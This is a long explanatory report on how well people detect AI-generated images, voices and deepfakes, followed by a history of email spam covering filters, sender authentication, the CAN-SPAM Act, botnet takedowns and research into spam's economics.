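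Shykula and colleagues also cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 56 papers, by Diel and colleagues, which found that people's ability to detect fakes was near chance. This pooled result is a reason for people to be less confident in their own eye, but it does not show how detectable a particular fake is, because that depends heavily on the generator and on who picked the image.

### Whether practice and training help

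Judging more pictures does little by itself to improve accuracy. Tan's participants were no more accurate in their last five trials than in their first five, and Pavão's improved only slightly when they repeated the test. In Pehlivanoglu's study, familiarity with the internet did not predict how well people judged faces. Skill with one medium also may not carry over to another. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, found that people detected both fake faces and fake voices better than chance, but not through one general ability.

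Instruction improves detection more than exposure does. Guo and colleagues gave participants a short video about telltale flaws, followed by practice questions with explanations. After lessons specifically on GPT-5 faces, accuracy on single images rose from 82 to 94 per cent. Accuracy had not declined significantly among the 342 people who returned five months later.

A general lesson covering all five generators was less useful. It left accuracy on single GPT-5 faces unchanged and lowered accuracy on faces from another generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5, from 88 to 81 per cent. The specific lessons worked because the researchers knew which generator's images the participants would see. Someone looking at a stranger's profile picture doesn't know which generator might have made it, and the flaws people learn to spot may disappear with the next release. Training office staff to recognise phishing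 emails, which workplace trials have tested, has a similar problem because the emails keep changing.

### When fakes are rare

Most of these experiments used roughly equal numbers of real and fake items. Fakes may be much rarer outside the laboratory, which would make a viewer's judgement that an item is fake much less reliable.

Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 pictures a person sees in a month are fake, and that the person judges both real and fake pictures correctly 60 per cent of the time. The person catches 6 of the 10 fakes but also calls 396 of the 990 genuine pictures fake. Of the 402 pictures the person calls fake, only 6, or about 1.5 per cent, are fake, compared with 1 per cent of all the pictures. Including the 4 missed fakes, the person makes 400 mistakes, whereas trusting every picture would have produced 10.

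Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, give the general rule, an application of Bayes' theorem:

Share of suspected items that are fake = (d × p) ÷ (d × p + f × (1 − p))

Here p is the share of items that are fake, d is the share of fakes the viewer catches, and f is the share of genuine items the viewer wrongly suspects. With 60 per cent accuracy, d is 0.6 and f is 0.4. If half of all pictures were fake, 60 per cent of the pictures the viewer suspected would be fake. If one in a hundred were fake, even a viewer with 95 per cent accuracy would wrongly suspect about five genuine pictures for every fake caught.

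The example assumes that people judge just as well when fakes are rare. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) offers some support for this. In experiments with 2,215 participants, the share of fabricated speeches had no significant effect on people's ability to tell real from fake.

When fakes are rare, a tool that seldom flags genuine pictures is more useful than one that catches most fakes. Tan and colleagues tested four general-purpose AI models on their images, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. None of the four called any of the 200 genuine photographs fake, so an image they flagged would deserve much more attention than one flagged on a person's hunch. But they caught only 44 per cent of the synthetic images on average, and 6 per cent of those from Gemini-3-Pro-Image.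 A negative result would therefore be almost no evidence that a picture was genuine if a forger could have used the best generator.

### Warnings and the liar's dividend

A warning could help if people only needed a reason to look closely. To test this, Lewis and colleagues showed nearly 1,100 British adults short videos of the actor Tom Cruise. One group saw five genuine clips, and another saw four genuine clips and a skilful deepfake. Without a warning, people who saw the deepfake were no more likely to report something out of the ordinary (33 per cent) than those who saw only genuine clips (34 per cent).

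A third group read that at least one of the five clips was fake, then watched the set that included the deepfake. Only 21.6 per cent marked the deepfake and nothing else. Another 45 per cent marked more than one video, so they wrongly marked at least one genuine clip.

The success rate is low partly because participants had to be right about all five clips. Someone who judged each clip independently with 74 per cent accuracy would get all five right at about the same rate. The words "at least one" also encouraged people to mark several. No unwarned group had to pick out fakes, so the experiment can't show how many of the false accusations the warning caused.

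Other results suggest more clearly that suspicion spreads to real videos. In the unwarned groups, people who already knew about deepfakes were about 12 percentage points more likely to report something odd, but whether they had watched a deepfake made no significant difference to how often they did so. Lewis and colleagues also cite experiments by Ternovski and colleagues in which a general warning about deepfakes made viewers disbelieve the clips shown with it, whether real or fake. Research on written news suggests that a warning about a specific item reduces trust in real news less than a general warning does.

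General suspicion helps anyone caught on a genuine recording, because they can dismiss it as fake. This benefit, called the liar's dividend, should grow as the public learns how good fakes have become. Kamali and colleagues mention a politician who has already used the tactic, publicly claiming that an authentic photograph of an opponent was AI-generated.

In Tan's study, participants called 51 per cent of genuine receipts and lists synthetic. A liar could exploit that doubt, and a customer whose only proof of purchase is a photograph might not be believed.

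There is also evidence that the dividend is limited. The experiments do not suggest that people have become more likely to reject genuine pictures since 2017. Nightingale's participants rejected 28 and 42 per cent of the originals, and the rates in the recent image studies lie between 26 and 44 per cent, although the materials differ too much for a firm comparison. The Illinois appeals court also did not let a defendant benefit from the dividend in its 2020 ruling. More importantly, people who doubt a picture in a test may not believe a politician's denial. None of these detection experiments included an accused person with an obvious motive to lie, whom viewers might distrust more than the recording.

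### What laboratory tests leave out

One objection to these tests is that they remove most of what people use to judge images in everyday life. Someone who sees a startling photograph can ask who published it, whether other outlets have the story and whether the event is plausible. News photography came to rely on trust in reputable sources, but participants can't use that trust when a researcher shows them an anonymous picture.

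*Warning* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023), a study of synthetic speech, cites experiments in which people used their political knowledge to recognise deepfakes of politicians. Its own experiment removed such help by using unfamiliar speakers who read neutral sentences. The 529 participants listened in English or Mandarin. Those who heard one clip at a time caught 73 per cent of the fakes and mistook 32 per cent of the genuine clips for fakes. Others heard a real and a synthetic version of the same sentence and picked out the fake 86 per cent of the time. The comparison clearly helped, but a person who receives a suspicious phone call will rarely have a genuine recording of the same words.

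However, context doesn't always help. Lewis and colleagues cite a study in which only half of the viewers realised that a deepfake of Barack Obama making a highly improbable statement was untrue. In another study, people tended to accept deepfakes that fitted their view of the world. Unlike participants who expect fakes, the unwarned viewers of the Tom Cruise deepfake had little reason to look for one or check the source.

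Criminals can also supply the context themselves. In 2020 a caller using a cloned voice asked a bank manager in Hong Kong to authorise transfers of $35 million. The manager recognised the voice as a company director's, and it was more convincing because he had spoken to the real director before. Mai and colleagues report that he sent $400,000 before he realised that something was wrong.

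## Email spam: what traffic measurements show about filters, laws and takedowns

The bank manager in Hong Kong had to judge a caller's voice on his own, but email users have software that discards most of the spam advertisers and criminals send them before they see it. Providers and security firms count this spam, and their counts provide an unusually detailed record of how well defences worked.

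### From bad manners to botnets

The senders of the 1978 ARPANET message and the 1994 Canter & Siegel advertisement used their own names, and both got into trouble for what they sent. Canter & Siegel posted on Usenet, a system of discussion groups, not by email. Ferrara recounts that the firm went out of business and Canter lost his licence to practise law. People who disapproved of spam could punish the senders while they were few and easy to identify.

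Brunton's history *Spam* mentions an early filtering experiment in which 45 of one user's 222 incoming messages were junk. By about 2000, mass spam was an established business. Participants at an FTC forum in spring 2003 agreed that email had reached a "tipping point" at which people might lose confidence in it, according to the FTC's *Effectiveness and Enforcement of the CAN-SPAM Act* (2005).

The main countermeasures against spam came between 2002 and 2024. In 2002 the programmer Paul Graham published "A Plan for Spam", an essay that popularised statistical filters. Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act in December 2003. Spammers increasingly sent their mail through botnets, networks of infected computers that they controlled remotely, and by 2004 an estimated 60 to 80 per cent of spam came from infected machines. Security researchers and internet companies began cutting off botnets' control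 servers in 2008. In February 2024 Google and Yahoo started requiring bulk senders to prove where their messages came from.

### Spam sent and spam received

Nobody counts all the world's email, so the table combines several counts by security firms of the messages that pass through their own systems. The figures come from the FTC's report, Kigerl's *CAN SPAM Act* (2009), the trade publications Government Technology, eWeek and SC Media, and the security firm Kaspersky (2026).

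| Period | Spam's share of email | Who counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 45% | An estimate from that year | Kigerl |
| Late December 2003 | 63% | MessageLabs | FTC |
| 2004 | 77% | MX Logic | Government Technology |
| January to August 2005 | 67% | MX Logic | FTC |
| July 2005 | 65% | MessageLabs | FTC |
| Early 2009 | 76% | MessageLabs | eWeek |
| Late March 2009 | 94–95% | Postini, Google's filtering service for businesses | SC Media |
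| 2025 | 45% | Kaspersky | Kaspersky |

The gap between the two figures for 2009 is larger than it looks, because 76 per cent means about three spam messages for every genuine one and 95 per cent means nineteen. The firms had different customers, and a firm that refuses connections from known spammers may not count the messages it never accepted. Only figures from the same firm can safely be compared, and the FTC followed this rule in its report.

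Spam's share of messages also overstates its load on the network. In the summer of 2004 spam made up 80 per cent of messages but only 21 per cent of email data, because the average spam message was less than a tenth the size of a genuine one.

The long-run fall is clearer in the number of messages. *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (2016) cites the security firm Symantec, which saw spam drop from a peak of 6 trillion messages a month to just under 1 trillion by 2012. Other firms found that volumes then fluctuated around the same level. Spam had also become less important to the botnet business, so some of the fall may reflect criminals finding better uses for infected computers.

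The amount of spam reaching inboxes fell much earlier. AOL reported that its members received 75 per cent less spam in 2004 than in 2003, although MX Logic recorded a rise in total spam volume that year. An FTC test provided better evidence than a company's own report. In July and August 2005, FTC staff posted email addresses on the internet for spammers to find, and the filters of two free email providers stopped 86 and 95 per cent of the spam that arrived. Kumaran (2023), in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, reported that Google's Gmail stopped more than 99.9 per cent of spam, phishing and malware.

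The differences between those percentages greatly affect how much spam a user sees. ITPro's *Spam volumes will be as big as ever, says Google* reports Google's estimate that someone without a filter would have received 45,000 spam messages in 2008, or about 123 a day. A filter that stopped 86 per cent would let through 17 a day, one that stopped 95 per cent would let through 6, and one that stopped 99.9 per cent would let through one every eight days. Google's success rate may be somewhat overstated, because a provider can count a missed message only if someone later recognises it as spam.

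People took between four and nine years to recognise spam as a problem after the first mass campaign in 1994. Two computer scientists published a call to action against it in 1998, and by 2003 Congress was also concerned. Large-scale defences followed in 2004 or 2005, about ten years after the first campaign.

It is harder to say when spam began to do less harm. Surveys by the Pew Internet & American Life Project found that the share of users annoyed by spam fell from 77 per cent in February 2004 to 67 per cent in January 2005. By 2012 spammers were also sending far fewer messages. But the FTC was already warning in 2005 that advertising was giving way to phishing and malicious software, and traffic counts give an advertisement for pills the same weight as a message used to empty a bank account. By 2012 spam was therefore probably less of a nuisance, but not necessarily less costly.

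### How a filter learns

Early filters followed fixed rules, which spammers soon made obsolete. Brunton describes one list of rules that treated a message as less suspicious if it came from a university's .edu address, because junk mail almost never did. Spammers then learned to forge such addresses and hijack university accounts.

Graham's filter learned from messages that its user had sorted into spam and wanted mail. It counted how often each word appeared in each group, then used Bayes' theorem to combine the evidence from different words.

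Suppose a filter has learned from 10,000 spam messages and 10,000 wanted ones, and that new mail is also half spam. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. The word "guarantee" appears in 20 per cent of the spam and 1 per cent of the wanted mail, or 2,000 and 100 messages. A new message containing it has a probability of 2,000 ÷ 2,100, or 95 per cent, of being spam.
2. The word "madam" appears in 10 per cent of the spam and 2 per cent of the wanted mail. If the two words occur independently within each pile, 200 spam messages and 2 wanted ones contain both. The probability rises to 200 ÷ 202, or 99 per cent.
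3. The filter compares the result with a threshold, for example 98 per cent, and moves the message to the junk folder.
4. If the user moves the message back, the program updates its counts, and both words become slightly weaker evidence of spam.

Programmers call this method naive because it treats words as if they occurred independently, which they don't. "Madam" and "guarantee" may turn up together in the same type of fraud, so the second word would add less evidence than the filter assumes. The method still sorts messages well because it only has to put them on the right side of the threshold.

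The threshold is high because losing a wanted message can do much more harm than letting spam through. Brunton reports that dealing with a spam message in the inbox takes about four seconds, whereas a wanted message in the junk folder might be a job offer. An earlier Bayesian filter had misclassified 1.16 per cent of wanted mail, while Graham reported a rate of 0.03 per cent on his own mail. Somebody who receives 20 wanted messages a day would lose one every four days at the first rate and one every five or six months at the second.

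Spammers could exploit the same arithmetic by adding innocent words, such as "though", "tonight" and "apparently", which Brunton says rarely occur in spam. If each appears in 1 per cent of spam and 5 per cent of wanted mail, adding all three to the example cuts the probability of spam from 99 to 44 per cent, and the message reaches the inbox. A spammer could also put the sales pitch in a picture, which a text filter could not read. Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010) reports that the average size of spam messages rose by 30 per cent in late March 2010 as such images became popular again.

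Large providers could use evidence that no single user had. A recipient might see only one odd message, but the same message may appear in thousands of the provider's mailboxes within minutes, and some of those recipients will report it as spam. Providers also shared and consulted blocklists of computers known to send spam. Some told the FTC in 2005 that they refused more than 80 per cent of email traffic at the moment of connection, so their content filters examined only the rest. Spammers could not get past this blocking by adding innocent words, because the provider refused the message before reading its text.

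Spammers used botnets partly to get around blocklists, because infected computers gave them a constant supply of new sending addresses. Internet providers could stop much of this traffic at its source by making customers' computers send mail only through the provider's own server and by limiting how much each customer could send. One provider told the FTC that these steps had cut spam from infected computers on its network to almost nothing. But the steps mainly benefited other companies' customers, and the world had more than 10,000 internet providers, so spammers could use the networks of those that did nothing.

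### Proving where a message came from

The basic email protocol lets a sender write almost anything in the "From" line, so a filter can't rely on that line to identify the sender. Engineers developed three checks to fix this, and the second and third each cover a weakness in the one before.

**SPF** (Sender Policy Framework) came first. The owner of a domain, such as ftc.gov, publishes a list of the computers that may send its mail. The receiving server looks up the list for the domain in the message's return address and checks whether the computer connecting to it is there. Recipients normally don't see this return address, so criminals can pass SPF with their own domain while the "From" line shows a bank's. SPF also tends to fail when somebody forwards a message, because the forwarding computer isn't on the original sender's list.

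**DKIM** (DomainKeys Identified Mail) adds a digital signature, which the sending server creates with a secret key and the receiving server verifies with a public key that the domain's owner publishes. A valid signature proves that someone with the domain's key signed the message and that nobody has since changed the signed parts. The signature usually survives forwarding, but the signing domain doesn't have to match the one in the "From" line.

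**DMARC** (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance), which a group of companies introduced in 2012, closes that gap. A message passes only if SPF or DKIM succeeds for a domain that matches the visible "From" address. The domain's owner publishes a policy to ask receivers to deliver, quarantine or reject messages that fail. DMARC can stop a criminal from using a bank's exact domain, but not from registering a similar one and sending authenticated mail from it.

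Email authentication was already well known by the mid-2000s. The FTC co-hosted a summit on it in November 2004, and in October 2005 the Direct Marketing Association told its members to authenticate their email or face discipline. But Gmail did not require any form of authentication from all senders until 2022, and its stricter rules for bulk senders took effect in February 2024.

Neither companies nor mail providers had much reason to adopt authentication first. A company gained little from authenticating its mail while providers still accepted messages without it, and a provider that rejected unauthenticated mail would have lost many of its customers' genuine messages. Under the 2005 plans, a failed check would only be one more input to the spam filter. Large organisations also had to find every department and contractor that sent mail in their name before they could safely ask receivers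 to reject all other mail using it.

Google had enough users to end the stalemate. Kumaran writes that Gmail users received 75 per cent fewer unauthenticated messages because of the 2022 requirement. Under the 2024 rules, anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses must authenticate their mail, offer one-click unsubscription and keep spam complaints below a set rate. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, the company began enforcing the rules more strictly in November 2025, with temporary and permanent rejections.

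Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*, a post by a company that sells authentication services, reports that Google counted 65 per cent fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a fall of 265 billion. For comparison, Gmail was already blocking nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day, or more than 5 trillion a year. Some of the fall probably came from newsletters whose owners had corrected their settings. Google's results therefore show that senders complied with the rules, but they don't measure how much fraud the rules prevented.

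### What CAN-SPAM changed

The CAN-SPAM Act, in force since January 2004, allowed unsolicited email but required commercial messages to carry accurate sender information and subject lines, a postal address and a way to opt out. The FTC, state authorities and internet providers could sue violators, and the Justice Department could prosecute the worst.

Established companies largely obeyed the CAN-SPAM Act, but spammers did not. FTC staff tested 100 leading online retailers in 2005 and found that all offered an opt-out and 89 honoured it. MX Logic examined 10,000 random unsolicited commercial emails a week in 2004, and Government Technology reports that 97 per cent broke the law. Compliance never reached 1 per cent in 2006, according to InformationWeek's *Can-Spam Law 'Big Disappointment'*.

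Kigerl ran the best before-and-after test of the law's effect on volume. He analysed about 2.07 million spam messages that arrived between 1998 and 2008 at addresses set up to attract spam, and found that the monthly number did not depart significantly from its earlier trend when the law took effect. The law also had no significant effect on how many messages offered an opt-out, gave a postal address or came from computers in the United States. The share with an accurate subject line fell by about nine percentage points, but the software that judged accuracy often disagreed with a human reader, and the decline seems to have begun in 2002.

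This is weaker evidence that the law failed than it seems, because Kigerl's margin of error is wide enough to include both an immediate fall in spam of about half and a rise of about two thirds. The estimate does make a dramatic effect unlikely. Spam also kept growing until 2009, which makes it hard to believe the law deterred much of it, although nobody knows how fast spam would have grown without the law.

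Enforcement may have mattered more than the law's existence. *Spammers should be given prison sentences under the CAN SPAM Act* (Kigerl, 2015) extended the analysis to 5.5 million messages and compared spam volumes with news reports of enforcement. Months with more trials and convictions tended to precede months with less spam, and more total days in detention were also associated with less spam. Fines made no detectable difference, perhaps because successful spammers could afford them. More news stories about arrests were associated with more spam, and Kigerl suggests that short detentions may have made the risk look trivial. These correlations give a reason to try longer sentences, but they don't prove that longer sentences would work, because filters, botnets and takedowns were all changing during the same period.

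The FTC, which enforced the law, judged it more favourably in 2005. It told the public that rigorous law enforcement had deterred spammers and that consumers were receiving less spam than in 2003. But in its own report, it attributed the drop in inbox spam to better technology, and the filter tests support that explanation.

Brunton argues that the law and the filters together drove semi-respectable marketers either to leave the business or to become outright criminals, because the opt-out notices the law required made their messages easy for filters to recognise. If he is right, the response to spam reduced a nuisance but left a more dangerous group of senders.

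Like CAN-SPAM, Google's 2024 rules require senders to identify themselves honestly and offer an easy way to unsubscribe. But they give bulk senders two days to process an unsubscribe request, while the law allows ten business days. More importantly, Google can enforce its rules by refusing to deliver the mail, without identifying the sender or winning a case in court.

### The McColo disconnection

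McColo was a Californian company that rented out servers, including to the people who controlled the largest botnets. On 11 November 2008 the two firms that connected it to the internet cut it off after seeing the results of a Washington Post investigation. Six major botnets lost contact with their controllers, which left the computers in them infected but without instructions to send spam. Because a newspaper's enquiries determined the date, the disconnection was close to a natural experiment.

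Google's *2008: The year in spam* (2009) reports that spam fell 70 per cent after McColo was disconnected. *Another one bytes the dust*, by the blocklist publisher Spamhaus, puts the drop at about 60 per cent and explains why others reported anything from 5 to 90 per cent. Blocklists already stopped most botnet spam, so a company that counted only what got past them saw little change. When McColo found another connection for a few hours on 15 November, its botnets started sending spam again, which is further evidence that the disconnection caused the drop.

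Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, examined seven weeks of email at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. One check, which rejected messages to non-existent addresses, stopped as many as 900,000 messages on some days before McColo was disconnected and about 50,000 a day afterwards. Genuine mail stayed fairly steady, so the fall wasn't part of a general decline in email. Blocklists became less useful for a time, because the spam they caught best had disappeared.

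*Spam levels recover* (Martin, 2009) reports that recovery began after two weeks and took four months. In late January Google reported that volume had risen 156 per cent since the disconnection. After a 70 per cent drop, that would be about three quarters of the old level. Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009) dates full recovery to the second half of March, while MessageLabs put it in February. If volume rose steadily over the four months, the disconnection prevented roughly six or seven weeks' worth of spam, a good result for cutting off one company.

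Spammers seem to have learned from the episode. Google's data suggested that they were building sturdier botnets and running them below full capacity to avoid attention. In 2009 spam took less than a month to recover from the disconnection of another hosting company, 3FN, and two days to recover from that of a third, Real Host. Security researchers then attacked botnets directly and crippled one with more than 250,000 infected computers, but Google still found spam fairly level in early 2010. A later statistical study, described in *Marked for Disruption* (2021), also found that most takedowns had little effect on an internet provider's spam after six weeks.

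McColo was a chokepoint, a service that many attackers needed and few firms provided, only because so many botnet controllers had chosen it as their host, and they could easily move to another. Spamhaus also noted that the controllers would have to infect many more computers to replace those they had lost, and that the disconnection had probably set back police investigations of McColo's customers.

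### The cost of filtering

Filtering also harms people who never sent or fell for spam, because it blocks some legitimate email. Lyris, a company that sells email marketing software, found that American providers wrongly filtered 3.3 per cent of its test messages in the first quarter of 2005 and 1.4 per cent in the second. These figures may be too high for personal email, since Lyris had an interest in the problem and marketing emails look more like spam. But even with a low error rate, someone who gets no reply can't tell whether the recipient ignored the message or never saw it. If the filter puts a message in a junk folder, the recipient can still recover it, but only by looking there.

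Users and businesses also paid for anti-spam products and services. The research firm Radicati expected this spending to reach nearly $1 billion in 2004, 50 per cent more than the year before. That is only a small part of what spam costs society, and the total far exceeds what spammers earn.

Small senders have more trouble with spam controls than large ones. The restrictions that stop infected computers from sending mail directly can also block a customer who runs a mail server at home or in a small office. Authentication takes technical knowledge, and in a survey by Mailgun, an email delivery company, 36.9 per cent of senders didn't know about the 2024 requirements. Most bulk senders did know, and the strictest rules don't apply to people who send only a few messages. But a charity or local newspaper whose mailing list grows large enough for those rules to apply has to meet the same technical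 standards as a multinational retailer, usually without its own email specialist.

Large providers also have an advantage in filtering, because their many mailboxes give them more examples of spam and more complaints to learn from. Nine American internet providers already held over 60 per cent of the consumer email market in 2005. By 2024 two companies could set conditions for bulk senders everywhere. Ferrara adds that the big providers keep their best methods secret, partly to protect their investment and partly because spammers would use them to evade the filters. An honest sender whose messages land in the junk folder may therefore struggle to find out why.

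## What researchers found inside the spam trade

Between 2008 and 2012 a group of computer scientists, most of them at the University of California, infiltrated the spam business to find out who made money from it. They found that spammers earned much less than some security experts had claimed, and that nearly all their sales depended on a few banks.

### How researchers got inside

Storm was one of the large botnets of 2008. Some of its infected computers sent spam, while others, called proxies, passed them instructions from the owners' servers. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, infected eight of their own machines so that Storm would use them as proxies. When instructions for a campaign came through, the researchers replaced the links to the spammers' website with links to a copy they had built, then counted the visitors.

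For *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues ordered goods from spam-advertised shops in 2010 using prepaid Visa cards. The cards' issuer gave them the payment records, which identified the bank that had collected the money.

Other evidence came from the sellers' own files. The journalist Brian Krebs wrote in *PharmaLeaks* (Krebs on Security, 2012) that he had received the databases of three online pharmacy businesses as a result of a turf war in the trade. He passed them to researchers, and a paper also called *PharmaLeaks* (McCoy, Pitsillidis and Jordan, 2012) analysed four years of transactions worth more than $170 million.

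The researchers set themselves ethical limits. The Storm team's proxies sent no spam, and Storm would have sent the same messages without them. The copied pharmacy showed an error page at the checkout, so nobody could enter a card number. Levchenko and colleagues bought only non-prescription remedies, replica goods and software they were already licensed to use, and no sales network received more than $277 from them. The purchases still gave some money to possible criminals, and the people who clicked on Storm's links had not agreed to take part in an experiment, though they were safer on the researchers' site than on the one they would otherwise have reached.

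### Twenty-eight orders

Over 26 days in March and April 2008, computers in the Storm botnet tried to send 347.6 million pharmacy advertisements containing the researchers' links. Mail servers accepted about 82.7 million, and filters then moved many of those to junk folders. The campaign produced 10,522 visits and 28 attempts to buy, or one attempt for every 12.4 million messages. The attempted purchases were worth $2,731.88 in total.

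Kanich and colleagues cite reports that the going rate for sending spam was a little under $80 per million messages. At that rate the campaign would have cost more than $25,000, about ten times what the shop would have taken in. Even at $20 per million it would have cost $6,950, or two and a half times the shop's takings. The spammer would have lost even more than these figures suggest, because pharmacies of this kind paid the advertiser a commission of only up to half of each sale. At the top commission, an average order of $98 would have earned the spammer about $49. To break even at $80 per million messages, the spammer would have needed about 1.6 orders per million, but the campaign produced 0.08.

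With only 28 orders, the true rate could plausibly be a third lower or almost 50 per cent higher, but neither would close the gap. The gap would also remain if spammers paid only for messages that a mail server accepted, since the spammer's half would still have been about $17 per million accepted messages. Returning customers would have narrowed it somewhat, since they accounted for up to 30 per cent of sales in leaked pharmacy records.

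Kanich and colleagues thought it more likely that Storm's owners were advertising for themselves and paid no market price. The pharmacy campaign used nearly the same mix of addresses as the campaigns that spread Storm, which only the owners would have run. If so, the main expense was the wages of a few good programmers, and the business was profitable but had thin margins.

The researchers' proxies handled about 1.5 per cent of Storm's workers. If the rest of the botnet performed equally well, the whole pharmacy campaign would have brought in about $7,000 a day, and $3.5 million a year if it had run continuously at its active rate. An IBM security specialist had claimed that Storm's spam was making "millions and millions of dollars every day".

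Storm's spam was much better at tricking people into running a program than at selling to them. Two other campaigns sent messages inviting people to download a program to view an electronic postcard, and the researchers replaced the malware with a harmless file. About one visitor in 12 ran it, whereas one visitor in 376 tried to buy from the pharmacy. Per message sent, the postcard campaigns were more than 50 times as successful.

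The Storm team had studied one botnet for a few weeks and warned against applying the rates they found elsewhere. Three years later, *Show Me the Money*, by Kanich, Weaver and colleagues, measured whole businesses. Many online shops number their orders in sequence, so a researcher who buys something on Monday and again on Tuesday can subtract the first order number from the second to see how many orders came in between. Seven pharmacies together received more than 82,000 orders a month, and three sellers of counterfeit software received more than 37,000. These figures are upper limits on completed sales, because the shops also numbered orders that the customer's bank later declined.

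The researchers' estimate of the average order at one pharmacy, Rx-Promotion, can be checked against its leaked accounts. Its recorded revenue for 27 days in 2010, divided by the estimated number of orders, was about $58 per order. The researchers had estimated $57 from its prices. The match is partly luck, since the order count was probably too high and the $57 estimate too low, but it makes a large error unlikely.

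### From message to sale

A single purchase could involve companies in half a dozen countries. Levchenko and colleagues traced one that began on 27 October 2010, when the Grum botnet sent an advertisement for Viagra:

1. The link in the message led to a domain name that someone had registered with a Russian company nine days earlier.
2. A computer in China translated the name into an internet address, and a machine in Brazil delivered the shop's web page.
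3. The shop belonged to an affiliate programme, a business that supplied websites, payment handling and goods to independent spammers and paid them commission. This one was based in Russia.
4. At the checkout, a payment page on a computer in Turkey took the card details.
5. The customer's bank sent the money through Visa's network to the seller's bank, Azerigazbank in Azerbaijan.
6. Ten days later the pills arrived from a supplier in Chennai, India.

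Levchenko and colleagues looked for the part of the spam trade most vulnerable to disruption. Over three months they collected almost a billion spam-advertised links and matched the shops behind them to 45 affiliate programmes. They tried to buy goods 120 times. Card issuers authorised 76 of the payments, sellers collected 56, and 49 of those orders arrived. Only 13 banks appeared in the records, and three of them handled payments for more than 95 per cent of the spam-advertised goods, weighted by the amount of spam.

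| Service | Largest provider's share | Alternatives | Cost of replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain registration | Almost 40% (NauNet, Russia) | About 900 accredited registrars | Under $1 per name when bought in bulk |
| Web hosting | Just over 10% (Evolva, Romania) | Thousands of hosting companies and millions of infected computers | From about $30 a month |
| Seller's bank | Over 60% (Azerigazbank, Azerbaijan) | Few banks willing to take such clients | Days or weeks, plus any money the old bank keeps |

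Domain registration was also concentrated, but registrars weren't a chokepoint because spammers could easily replace them. If NauNet had cancelled every spammer's domain, the spammers could have bought new ones elsewhere within minutes. McColo's customers found new hosting in much the same way after 2008. Replacing a bank was harder, because the seller had to persuade another bank to accept a client likely to bring fines and refund claims. Banks commonly held back a tenth of such a client's revenue for three to six months as security, and a seller in trouble could lose all the money held back.

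Sellers also couldn't easily do without cards. Most Western customers had a Visa or MasterCard, and over 95 per cent of one large pharmacy's revenue came through card networks. The estimate of three banks rests on 76 payments, all by Visa, and on the assumption that every shop in a programme used the same bank. The researchers found only two exceptions. They kept buying for another four months, during which many programmes changed banks but only one new bank appeared.

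### When the card networks acted

In June 2011 Visa tightened its rules for banks that served online pharmacies and other high-risk sellers, and raised its fines. Brand owners could now buy a counterfeit from a website, trace the seller's bank and complain to the card network, which would press the bank to close the account. A test purchase cost a few tens of dollars, while losing the account could cost a large seller more than $1 million in withheld revenue.

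*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) followed 40 affiliate programmes for about two years, covering 429 successful orders and 30 banks. The study also used records of about 170 complaints to compare accounts that closed after a complaint with accounts that went out of use for other reasons. The table gives the result of the next attempt to buy from the same programme.

| Next purchase | Pharmacies, no complaint (141 accounts) | Pharmacies, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
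|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No successful purchase | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints usually drove a seller out of its bank, but they did not make pharmacies more likely to stop taking cards. Sellers of counterfeit software were hit harder, although 16 accounts are too few for a precise estimate. From November 2011 one large software company targeted every seller of its products and complained again whenever a seller found a new bank. Sellers' messages confirm the damage. One programme told its spammers that it was closing while it looked for another bank, and a forum member wrote that all such programmes had closed. A Latvian bank that several of them used also collapsed that month for unrelated reasons, so the complaints did not cause all of the damage.

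Only the owner of a brand could complain about it, so two programmes selling software kept their accounts by dropping the complaining company's products. Pharmacies began to replace branded drugs with generic versions for the same reason. They also hid their business from the card networks by describing payments falsely, for example as groceries or cosmetics. About 10 per cent of pharmacy payments were misdescribed in 2010, and almost 70 per cent were by mid-2012.

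Other sellers tried to keep investigators out by telephoning new customers or demanding a copy of their driving licence. This was expensive too. One spammer complained that only about 10 per cent of orders were going through after his pharmacy introduced an identity check. Sellers later found cheaper methods. McCoy (2016) described payment processors that used anti-fraud software to recognise test purchases and shared blacklists of suspected investigators.

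Payment pressure was therefore more effective than taking down servers, but it had to be repeated constantly. It worked best when a company with a large financial interest was willing to pursue every seller. Most people who received spam had no such company acting for them, and brand owners had little reason to care about spam for other products.

### The ratio of cost to revenue

*The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimates that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the shops they advertised took in about $200 million a year worldwide. Spam therefore cost other people about $100 for every dollar its senders and sellers took in, an externality ratio of about 100 to 1.

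The revenue estimates come from the infiltration studies. *Show Me the Money* estimates monthly revenue for ten businesses, which adds up to $64 million a year if customers bought the cheapest item and $118 million if they bought a more typical one. They included five of the six largest spam-advertised pharmacies and nearly all the spam-advertised software trade, so an estimate of $200 million for the whole market looks reasonable, and perhaps generous.

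The cost side includes the time home users lose to spam, the wages employers pay staff while they delete it, and what companies and email providers spend on filters and extra servers. Better filtering moves some of the cost from users to firms, and Rao and Reiley write that the total would be much higher without it.

The time people lose to spam is the hardest part of its cost to estimate. If 200 million Americans each delete five spam messages a day, spend four seconds on each, and value their time at $20 an hour, each person loses about two hours a year, worth $40. Together they lose $8 billion a year. Halving either the value of their time or the number of messages lowers that figure to $4 billion. Nobody can observe the true total, but Rao and Reiley chose a more cautious one than the $50 billion that other writers often cited.

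Revenue also overstates what the trade gained. Rx-Promotion lost about 10 per cent of its revenue to refunds and disputed payments and 8.5 per cent to processing fees, before it paid for any pills. If the same held for the whole trade, its gain was at most about $160 million and the ratio at least 125 to 1. But the calculation leaves out any benefit to customers, most of whom seem to have received what they ordered.

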